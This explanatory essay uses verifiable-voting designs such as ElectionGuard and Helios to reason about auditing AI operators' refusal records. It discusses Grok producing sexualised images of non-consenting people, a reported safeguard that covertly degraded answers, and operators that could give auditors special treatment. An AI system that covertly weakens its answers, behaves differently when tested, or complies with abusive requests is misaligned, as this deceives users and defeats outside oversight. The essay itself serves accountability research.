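# What end-to-end verifiable elections teach about auditing the refusals of deployed AI models

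## The claim to be checked and the ideas borrowed from elections

In an end-to-end verifiable election, voters can check that the system recorded and collected their own votes correctly, and anyone can check the count. Neither check requires trust in the officials, the machines or the software. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) traces the idea of securing elections with cryptography to a 1981 paper by David Chaum. Designs for real polling stations began to appear in 2004. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) reports that Takoma Park, Maryland, used one in 2009, the first known use in a secret-ballot election for public office in the United States.

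Companies that run AI models now face a similar demand for evidence. Such a company, the operator, receives requests from users, and its system refuses some of them, meaning that it decides not to produce what was asked for. The operator claims that it received certain requests, refused the ones its policy forbids and answered the rest. OpenAI estimated in November 2024 that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of five American politicians in the month before the presidential election. In February 2026 the company said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but OpenAI also ran the servers that received the requests and kept the record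 of what happened to them.

### One request, from intake to log

Suppose a chemist asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to help design a drug molecule. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes most of what happens next.

The request first reaches the intake at Anthropic's servers, where the operator can record it or drop it. Automated safety filters, called classifiers, then check it. They run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files, so text the chemist never typed can trigger one. The filters stop a large fraction of requests on some biology topics, including drug design.

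If no filter fires, Fable writes the reply, which may itself be a refusal. If a filter fires while the chemist is using the Claude app, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. The app shows a notice of the switch and labels the reply with that model's name. The API, the interface that other programs use, doesn't switch models unless the developer has set this up. Without that setup, it returns a stop reason and the status code 200, the web's standard code for success.

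The operator also needs a log entry. A useful one would record the time, the request or a fingerprint of it, the filter's verdict, the model that answered and the outcome. The chemist sees the reply and perhaps a notice, but not this entry.

Four things can go wrong along this path without any outsider noticing. First, the operator can drop the request at intake. The chemist sees an error message and tries again, but the log has no record of the first attempt. The log's totals still add up because they never included the dropped request.

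The operator can also record the wrong outcome, even without bad intent. A program that logged only status codes would count the API refusal as a success. The case in the app is ambiguous even to a careful record-keeper, because the chemist asked Fable, which did not answer, and Opus answered instead. If a log has only two categories, "refused" and "answered", neither fits this case well.

A request can go through a different model or filter from the one the operator has declared. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card (the long safety document that accompanies a new model) described a safeguard aimed at people who use the model to develop advanced AI systems of their own. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original statement that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer,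 but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering prompts or by adjusting the model's internal activity or weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised visible switches and stated reasons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement. The critics had learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's own 319-page document, since a user who received a weakened answer would have had little evidence of it.

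Faults can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in more text at once. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server when using the company's programming tool. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. An operator can therefore make a false statement about its service in good faith.

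Finally, the operator can add entries for requests that nobody sent. A company that wanted to look strict could pad its count of refusals this way, and there would be no user to complain about the false entries.

Outsiders can already send their own requests and study the replies, as they did in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated disinformation tests from the spring on six AI image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Such tests are good evidence of how a service treats the tester, but they don't show what it did with other people's requests or whether it recorded them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the interface that users see and have no control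 over internal logging.

Even the narrower question of which model wrote a reply takes some work to answer from outside. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model to save money, which is hard to catch because most replies are unaffected. *AgentProv* (2026) found that tests based on the wording of replies can wrongly flag an honest provider because it puts its own standing instructions before the user's text. Its alternative test compares which software tools a model calls, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried. Probing can therefore detect some substitutions, but not dropped requests or invented entries, which leave no reply to probe.

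### Why elections are a fair comparison

Election researchers start by assuming that anyone may cheat. Bernhard and colleagues count voters, election staff, system designers, manufacturers and outside parties as potential adversaries. An announced result is therefore worth little without evidence, and the evidence has to convince the losers, who have the strongest motive to doubt it.

Some people have reason to distrust an AI operator, much as losing candidates have reason to distrust a vote count. They include a chemist whose legitimate request was blocked by a filter and a critic who suspects that the service answers dangerous requests when nobody is looking. Competitors may have the strongest grounds for suspicion. The hidden safeguard of June 2026 affected people developing advanced AI, including some of Anthropic's rivals, and only Anthropic held the record of whose answers it had weakened,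 as if a candidate were counting the votes. The operator also has reason to distrust users, because a user can fake a screenshot of a refusal that never happened.

A 2015 election in New South Wales, Australia, shows the danger of relying on the organiser's account. The state took 280,000 votes over the internet through a system named iVote. Voters could telephone a verification service and hear their votes read back. The electoral commission announced that 1.7% of iVote's users had done so and that none of them had identified any anomalies. More than a year later, the public learned that 10% of the verification attempts had failed to find any vote at all. Bernhard and colleagues note that the same rate across all the iVote ballots would have been enough to change the result in at least one seat. A failed attempt did not necessarily mean a lost vote, since the caller may have entered a wrong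 number. But the public could not tell lost votes from callers' mistakes, and for more than a year it had only the commission's summary.

### The election properties and their counterparts

Ali and Murray follow an imaginary voter, Alice, through an end-to-end verifiable voting system. Alice chooses a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a receipt containing her encrypted vote. In the booth, she can challenge the machine to prove that the encryption matches her choice. After the polls close, the election authority posts all receipts on a public website, where Alice looks for hers. Anyone can then repeat the calculation that turns the posted receipts into a result. The encryption keeps Alice from proving to a vote-buyer how she voted.

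Bernhard and colleagues break this kind of assurance into separate properties. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions, each with a corresponding question about an AI request.

| Property | Meaning in an election | Question about an AI request |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | Voters can verify for themselves that the system recorded their selections correctly | Does the record match what I sent and what I got back? |
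| Collected as cast | Voters can verify that the record of their vote entered the tally correctly | Is that record in the log from which the operator draws its figures? |
| Tallied as collected | Anyone can verify that the count includes every valid collected vote correctly | Can anyone check that the declared rules, applied to the logged requests, give the reported refusals? |
| Eligibility verifiability | Observers can check the list of people who voted, so that nobody can add votes | Did a real user send every request in the log? |
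| Collection accountability | A voter who finds her vote missing holds evidence that convinces an independent party | If my request is missing, can I prove that I sent it? |
| Dispute resolution | When two participants disagree about who acted honestly, a third party can decide correctly | When the user and the operator disagree, can someone else tell who is right? |
| Software independence | An undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome | Could a bug change the reported refusals without leaving any sign? |

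A misrecorded outcome breaks the first of these properties, a dropped request breaks collected as cast, and an invented entry breaks eligibility verifiability. The use of an undeclared model or filter falls under tallied as collected, but the analogy with elections is weakest there. Counting votes is simple arithmetic under public rules, whereas operators usually keep private the filter and model that produce refusals. An outsider with a complete log could therefore recount the refusals but couldn't repeat the decisions behind them.

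A person can find an error without being able to prove it. Helios, an internet voting system that universities and professional societies use, is end-to-end verifiable but lacks collection accountability, so a voter can discover that her vote is missing but have no way to prove it. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014), a pamphlet for election officials, also describes the opposite problem, in which voters can falsely accuse an honest system because receipts are easy to counterfeit. Some systems therefore print a digital signature on each receipt, but a cheating machine could print invalid signatures on just the receipts for votes it is going to discard. Voters have to check the signature before leaving the polling place, which they cannot do unaided. An AI user's computer could check a signature immediately, but the operator often supplies the app that would do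 the checking.

Software independence is the most general of the properties, and it does not specify what evidence should replace trust in the software. Paper ballots can provide that evidence if someone has kept them complete and intact. An AI service has no equivalent of paper ballots when the same software decides on a request and writes the only record of the decision. Bernhard and colleagues also define a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election. This form is only partly achievable for AI refusals, because an operator can correct a false log entry but cannot take back a dangerous answer.

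### Hashes, commitments, signatures and chains

Four cryptographic tools do much of the work in such systems, and they recur in proposals for AI logs.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a message of any length. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern formula, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that share a hash, so a hash can serve as a message's fingerprint.

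A commitment fixes a message now and keeps it hidden until later. The operator joins the message to a long random number and publishes the hash of the two. When the operator later reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the message has not changed. Without the random number, an outsider could hash "refused" and "answered" and see which one matched. A voting machine has to commit to an encrypted ballot before the voter indicates whether to cast or challenge it. Otherwise, the machine could be programmed to encrypt votes correctly only when challenged. At a research seminar in October 2025, Josh Benaloh argued for replacing encryption with commitments for in-person voting, which would remove the need for secret keys and for trustees to guard them. The argument appears in the seminar's report, by Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer, in *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*.

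A digital signature ties a message to its signer. The signer keeps a private key, which is needed to produce a valid signature on a message, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If an operator signs a receipt for a request, the operator cannot plausibly deny issuing it, and the user cannot forge one. The signature does not show that the signed statement is true.

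In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so hiding the change requires recomputing every later hash. Anyone who wrote down the latest hash last week can therefore detect a change to anything older. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the operator wrote them. It doesn't ensure completeness, meaning that everything that happened is in the log. An operator can drop a request at intake and build a valid chain from the remaining ones, and it can also include invented entries.

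### How many checks are enough

Outsiders cannot examine every request, and random checks can make up for much of this. Suppose that a share *p* of cases is bad. One random check then misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of cases are bad, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This probability barely depends on the total number of cases, so 300 checks are about as effective for a service with a million requests as for one with a billion. This is why Benaloh and colleagues can say that a tiny fraction of voters can usually produce compelling evidence about an election.

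Rarer problems take many more checks to find. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, when the rate was 16%, 18 checks would have given the same 95% chance of catching at least one case. At the initial rate of 0.8%, it would have taken about 370. Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so it would have taken about 10,000 checks, and 300 would have had less than a 10% chance of catching a case.

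These figures also assume that checkers recognise every bad case they examine, but a deliberately weakened answer looks much like a mediocre one. If checkers spot only half of the bad cases, the effective *p* halves and the required number of checks roughly doubles.

The checks must be random, and the system must be unable to predict them. A voting machine cannot know which voters will challenge it, but an AI operator knows which account sent each request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company refines its filters partly by taking account of "trust signals", so an auditor's new account may well be treated differently from a long-standing customer's. Auditors could also miss a safeguard that affects few users. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and volunteers from the rest might have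 found nothing, however many took part. Nor can a sample from the operator's log include requests that the operator left out of the log, however large the sample is.

### Where the comparison is strained

An election has one outcome, the set of winners. A few lost ballots don't change it when the margin is wide, and risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, take advantage of this. Refusals have no winner or margin. Under a policy against helping with weapons, a single wrong answer in ten million requests may matter, and it would take about 30 million random checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error that rare.

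Elections also end, so officials can publish a final list after the polls close for voters to compare with their receipts. An AI service receives requests continuously, and its rules change over time. Anthropic updated its biology filter on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Two users on different platforms could have sent the same words to the same model that afternoon and had them checked by different filters. To check whether the operator applied its declared filter, an outsider needs to know which filter it had declared for that platform at that time.

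The lack of a voter list is probably a greater loss. Election observers can use the list to compare the number of ballots with the number of people who came to vote, and to check that each person was entitled to vote. Anyone can open an account with an AI service, one program can send a million requests, and only the operator has a list of accounts. Observers therefore can't detect missing or invented requests by counting users unless a party outside the operator's control keeps its own record.

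Auditing AI refusals looks easier in one respect, because a user can ordinarily keep the whole exchange and show it to anyone. Voters must not be able to prove how they voted, or others could buy or force their votes. Election systems therefore use elaborate measures to provide coercion resistance, which lets a voter appear to obey a coercer and still vote freely.

People have weaker motives to check a model's refusals than to check their votes, though. Voters share an interest in an honest count, yet Ali and Murray report that only a very small percentage of them verify their votes in trials. A chemist who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, but a person who asked for help with a weapon and got it has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the operator may too.

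## Grok, early 2026: outsiders test a company's stated restrictions

On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a feature for editing photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. A user could mention Grok's account in a public post and ask it to change someone's picture, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Many users asked it to undress the people in the pictures, including children.

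X first responded on January 3, 2026, by blaming users and warning that they could lose their accounts for such requests. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM is child sexual abuse material) noted that the company did not apologise for how Grok itself worked. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

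### Estimates of the volume

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the approximately 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X in the first 11 days. It classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

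With a sample that large, chance accounts for less than one percentage point of error in the 65%. The group's estimate of 23,338 images of children is less certain, because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample and could be off by a fifth through chance alone. Classification is the bigger concern for both figures. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. Its total may therefore include images of people who had consented and of people who do not exist.

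Both organisations could count these images only because Grok had posted them in public. The counts don't measure how many requests Grok refused in the same period.

### What X said it had blocked

In its January 14 statement, which DW quoted, X's safety team said it had "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), the team also said that the restriction applied to "all users, including paid subscribers", and that X would geoblock the creation of such images where they were illegal.

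X's stated restrictions covered less than they seemed to. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* pointed out that X had set different rules for people who tagged the Grok account in a post and people who used the separate Grok tab. The flat ban applied only to the account. Elsewhere, whether X blocked the images depended on the user's location, and X did not list the places where it would block them.

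Malaysia and the Philippines acted on the announcement anyway and lifted their blocks on Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The British regulator Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open, and the European Commission said it would assess them.

### Tests by reporters

On the evening of the announcement, reporters at The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person, according to a copy of their article on the site techyes. This didn't contradict the sentence about the Grok account, because the reporters had used the app rather than the account.

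Reuters ran a larger test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain sent Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories in which the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

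According to The Independent, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28 they sent 43 more requests, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29. Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined all of them.

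Of the 98 requests to Grok, 24 failed to produce a sexualised image, but Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no reply, showed a generic error message or returned pictures of different people who were apparently AI-generated. A reporter who sees an error message cannot tell whether a filter stopped the request or a server failed. If the operator counted all 24 as refusals, the reporters could not show that it was wrong.

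The success rate fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second. If the two sets of requests were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The operator may also have changed something. Reuters had asked for comment five days before the second round, so xAI knew by then that reporters were testing Grok. Reuters could not determine the cause. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies," and neither it nor X answered Reuters' questions about changes to the system.

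### One video in a Dutch court

xAI gave a fuller answer in Amsterdam. Offlimits, a Dutch centre that combats online sexual abuse, had sent X and xAI a formal notice on February 4 and then sued them together with a victims' fund. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that xAI's lawyers told the court on March 12 that stringent safeguards had been in place since January 20. They categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted non-consensual intimate images. Reuters had obtained its 29 images in the second round a week after that date.

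On March 9, the defendants sent Offlimits a letter with the same categorical denial. That day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person, and Grok turned it into a sexualised video without checking for consent. The judges found that this raised "reasonable doubt" about the certainty with which the companies had described their measures. They also noticed that xAI argued both that Grok could no longer generate child sexual abuse material and that nobody could technically give a 100% guarantee.

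One successful test mattered this much because the companies had made an absolute claim. If they had said that Grok blocked 99% of such requests, the video would have proved very little. At the hearing, xAI argued more modestly that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for the actions of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

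On March 26 the court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and ordered X to stop offering Grok while the violations continued. Each company faced a penalty of €100,000 a day. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the court capped the penalty at €10 million and required both companies to confirm in writing how they had complied. This gave Offlimits the right to another statement from the operator, but Jahangir mentions no right to inspect the operator's records when describing the order.

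### A sample of other people's requests

Testers normally see only the replies to their own requests, but anyone could read the exchanges between Grok's public account and other users. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied these exchanges from February 19 to March 27, well after the restrictions. They set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times and collected the latest exchanges, about 20 per visit. This gave them an approximately random sample of two million conversations.

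In 50,041 of these, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

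These images are stronger evidence against X's January statement than the Reuters test, because they came from the account X said it had restricted. About 60% of the confirmed cases involved requests for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, so a brief fault is an unlikely explanation.

The 3% figure may be too low. To check the AI model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations by hand, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it had cleared. The model's reported recall, the share of true cases that it caught, was about 98%, which implies roughly one miss among the 100 cleared conversations. At that rate, it would have missed about 470 cases in the full set, and the true share would be nearer 4%. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate. The three researchers also sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or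 showed a real person. Even an auditor with a complete log would face such disagreements about which requests the operator should have refused.

The campaign group's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the fall can't be read as the effect of the restrictions. The group counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those in which a user had explicitly asked to sexualise a real person. The 3% is also not the rate at which the safeguards failed, because the researchers kept only conversations with an image and so excluded requests that Grok turned down in words.

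The cases were also concentrated, with nine users accounting for a fifth of them. A handful of testers could easily get only refusals while more practiced users got images. The study could identify those users only because they had made their requests in public, and the Grok app has no comparable public page.

### The limits of test requests

Suppose Grok had refused all 98 of Reuters' requests. By the formula for random checks, a system that failed on 3% of such requests would still have had about a 5% chance of refusing all 98. This calculation assumes that the requests were a random sample of all users' requests, but the reporters wrote them to probe the restrictions. For the same reason, the 45 successes in 55 attempts don't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

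More requests would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't show that the operator treated the testers like everyone else. Ofcom faced this problem when it decided to test Grok itself. On February 17 it published a notice that its researchers would examine X and Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The researchers would use accounts that Ofcom managed. An operator that wanted to impress the regulator would have known when the tests were planned, and might have been able to identify the accounts. The published tests don't show that X or xAI gave testers special treatment, but they couldn't rule it out. For a later study of several platforms, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) allows for accounts that are "not attributable to Ofcom", which are harder for an operator to recognize.

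The law also makes the most important restriction the least safe for reporters and researchers to test. In Britain it is a crime to possess an intimate image of a child, even an artificial one, so an outsider who tested the restriction on such images and found a failure would possess an illegal image.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, cites the Grok incident as the reason for proposing a public log of refusals. Kamimura argues that outsiders couldn't verify whether refusals had occurred or whether xAI enforced its safeguards. The second claim is too strong, since Reuters, Offlimits and the Delft researchers all found failures of enforcement. But they couldn't establish how many other users Grok had refused.

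### What regulators obtained

Regulators can demand records that reporters cannot. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, opened a formal investigation on January 12 and sent its first legally binding requests for information the following week. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that companies must answer these requests accurately and completely or face fines. It also says that Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because British law covers chatbots only in certain cases. The Verge's reporters had got their images from the app, so part of the problem was outside Ofcom's powers. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation that covers both X and xAI.

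By October 14, Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information" and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, but it had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) does not say whether the information includes records of requests that Grok refused.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's regular reports would not have helped much, since Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk assessments X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated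 the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's case was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it planned to prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered it to stop producing them. Like the Dutch court that demanded written confirmation, the 35 attorneys general asked the company to describe its own safeguards. No regulator has publicly reported seeing Grok's internal refusal records, although Ofcom or the Commission may have seen them in confidence.

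X must keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). This should stop the company from deleting evidence while the European Commission investigates.

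## ElectionGuard: ballots that voters can challenge and look up

xAI knew that reporters were testing Grok before Reuters' second round began, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that changed the results. A dishonest voting machine could exploit the same knowledge by recording votes correctly during checks and altering others. Election researchers therefore make the machine fix its record of a vote before the voter reveals whether she will check it or cast it. They often call this a Benaloh challenge, after the Microsoft cryptographer Josh Benaloh.

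Microsoft started ElectionGuard, a free set of software tools that includes the procedure, in 2018. The tools usually run alongside a town's ordinary voting equipment and produce a second, encrypted count that outsiders can check. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and reports on its use in several American elections.

### One vote, step by step

Before the election, a few guardians, usually respected local people, jointly create a pair of keys. The public key encrypts the votes. Each guardian keeps a share of the private key, so none can decrypt anything alone. The guardians in Preston, Idaho, in November 2022 were a former county clerk and a former member of an election oversight committee, according to ElectionGuard's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*.

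A voter in Preston marked a paper ballot and fed it into a scanner. The scanner read the marks, encrypted them and printed a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted choices. The scanner's screen showed the choices it had read, and the voter could then cast or cancel the ballot.

If the voter cast her ballot, the paper dropped into a bin and the encrypted copy went into the count. If she cancelled, the scanner returned the paper and she started again with a new ballot. Cancelling works as a challenge because the guardians later decrypt the cancelled copy and officials publish its contents beside its code. Officials never count that copy, because if they did, the voter could use her code to prove how she had voted.

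After the polls closed, every encrypted ballot went onto a public website. A voter could look up a ballot by typing in its code or scanning it with a phone. The site confirmed that a cast ballot was included in the count and showed when it was cast. It showed the decrypted choices for a challenged ballot.

ElectionGuard also allows faster challenges, in which the device immediately reveals the secret random number it used to encrypt the ballot. An app on the voter's phone can then repeat the encryption and check that it produces the same code. This feature was not available in Preston, or in College Park, Maryland, which used ElectionGuard a year later.

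### Adding votes without reading them

The encryption lets anyone add up votes without decrypting them. Each option on a ballot becomes a 1 if the voter chose it and a 0 if she didn't. To encrypt a vote *v*, the device picks a secret random number *r* and records the pair

(*g*^*r*, *K*^(*r* + *v*)).

Here *g* is a fixed public number and *K* = *g*^*s* is the public key, where *s* is the private key that the guardians hold in shares. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime, which makes it infeasible to work backwards to *r* or *s*.

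Multiplying numbers with the same base adds their exponents. Multiplying all the voters' pairs for one option therefore gives

(*g*^*R*, *K*^(*R* + *T*)),

where *R* is the sum of the random numbers and *T* is the number of votes for that option. The guardians use their shares to raise the first part to the power *s*, which gives *K*^*R*. They divide the second part by this and are left with *K*^*T*. Since *T* cannot be larger than the number of voters, a computer can find it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If three voters encrypt 1, 0 and 1, the guardians end up with *K*^2 without having decrypted any single vote.

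Without a check, a device could encrypt 500 instead of 1, so each encrypted vote comes with a proof that it contains only a 0 or a 1. The guardians also publish a proof that they decrypted the total with the right key. Both are zero-knowledge proofs, which a checker can verify without learning the secret numbers involved. If enough guardians conspired, they could read individual votes, but they couldn't forge a proof of a false total even if all of them conspired with the election administrator.

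### Why the code comes first

None of these proofs shows that the scanner encrypted what the voter marked. A scanner could read a vote for Smith, display "Smith" and encrypt a vote for Jones. The published total would then correctly count the encrypted votes, even though they differ from what voters marked.

A challenge can catch this because the voter already holds the code. If the scanner encrypted Jones, the opened ballot will show Jones, and the scanner can't replace it with a ballot for Smith that has the same hash. If the voter had announced the challenge before the scanner printed the code, the scanner could have encrypted Smith this time and resumed cheating with the next voter.

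People who use the system don't always see why the order matters. Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023*, quote a voter who thought the slip of paper should come out only after he had pressed the button to cast his ballot. A scanner that worked this way could alter the ballot without risking a challenge. According to Benaloh and colleagues, some organisations that used ElectionGuard wanted voters to announce their challenges in advance, or wanted to drop challenges altogether. A dishonest device can pass every challenge that is announced in advance, however many there are.

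### A device that alters 2% of ballots

In an election with 10,000 voters, a device that switches 200 votes from Smith to Jones moves the margin by 400 votes, or four percentage points. If 100 voters challenge at random, each has a 98% chance of getting a correctly encrypted ballot. The chance that all 100 do is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the device has an 87% chance of being caught. With 149 challenges, the chance rises to 95%.

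Real voters have challenged far less often. ElectionGuard was first used publicly in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020, where 398 people voted and there were four challenges. Four challenges have only an 8% chance of exposing a device that alters 2% of ballots. The required number barely depends on the size of the election, so small towns need more challenges per voter. In Fulton, 149 challenges would have meant more than one for every three voters.

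Fulton's paper ballots provided better evidence. A hand count differed from ElectionGuard's total by one vote, and a recount found that someone had put a ballot in the wrong pile. After the correction, the totals matched.

The calculation also assumes that the device can't predict who will challenge. In College Park this assumption failed for the voters who voted by mail, about a third of the total. Officials scanned their ballots, so these voters received no codes and could not check that the count included their votes, as ElectionGuard (2023) acknowledged before the election. A dishonest scanner could have altered only those ballots and faced no challenges, though the paper ballots would still have shown the true votes.

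### How many people checked

In College Park's November 2023 election, 962 of the 1,468 voters voted in person and could take a code home. In exit interviews, 43% said they planned to use it, compared with 73% in Preston. The lookup site recorded 52 successful lookups by phone scan and between 100 and 400 more by typed code. The site could not distinguish between visitors, so one person may account for several lookups.

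In *ElectionGuard 2023 Trial in College Park, Maryland*, Kropf and Mikkelsen (2024) surveyed residents, including about 127 who had voted in person. Of these, 32 (26%) had tried to look up their ballots. The share among all in-person voters was probably lower, since 90% of respondents said they voted in every election they could.

Still, voters made enough lookups to provide useful evidence. If the system had left 2% of the in-person ballots off the list, 152 lookups by different voters chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing ballot. Recognising it would have been difficult, because six of the 32 people in the survey failed to confirm their ballots and a voter can't easily tell a mistyped code from a missing ballot. Callers to the verification service in New South Wales had the same problem.

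Challenges produced much less evidence. About 13% of the in-person respondents said they had challenged a ballot, but only four people checked on the website whether the scanner had recorded it correctly. An opened ballot is useful only if somebody compares it with what the voter marked. If all 962 in-person voters had behaved like the respondents, about 30 would have challenged a ballot and checked the result. Thirty such checks would have a 45% chance of catching a device that alters 2% of ballots.

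One respondent raised a different doubt, asking "why do I trust the webpage even if I trust the math?" Anyone could download the full election record and search it without relying on the website. MITRE, an American research organisation, wrote its own program to check the encrypted count and ran it immediately after the elections in Preston and College Park. The check confirmed the count but could not detect whether the scanner had misread or altered a vote before encrypting it.

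Some designs depend less on voters' diligence. In *Audit-or-Cast*, Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues (2026) propose that the voter choose at random between auditing and casting, and start again after each audit. With a fair coin, each dishonest attempt has a one-in-two chance of being audited, so the chance of altering ten votes undetected is about one in a thousand. A failed audit also gives the voter a proof she can publish. But she has to make two attempts on average, though software could handle most of the steps.

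Another approach is to have independent auditors do the checking. According to Benaloh and colleagues, Peter Ryan argued at the October 2025 seminar on elections that auditors can check encrypted votes before anyone votes if the system commits to them in advance. Takoma Park, Maryland, used a similar idea in a 2009 election with 1,728 voters (Carback, Chaum and colleagues, 2009). The city's system, Scantegrity II, printed a code in invisible ink beside each candidate, and the code appeared when the voter filled in the bubble. Voters could look up their codes online. An outside auditor also took ballots at random throughout election day, exposed all their codes and later compared them with the published records.

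### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its board with Helios, the internet voting system that lets voters detect missing votes but not prove that they are missing. Members voted from October 17 to November 16, 2025, but nobody could compute the result.

Helios could decrypt the totals only with all three of the association's trustees, who do the same job as ElectionGuard's guardians. One trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key, according to the association's statement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). The association held a second vote from November 21 to December 20 (IACR, 2025).

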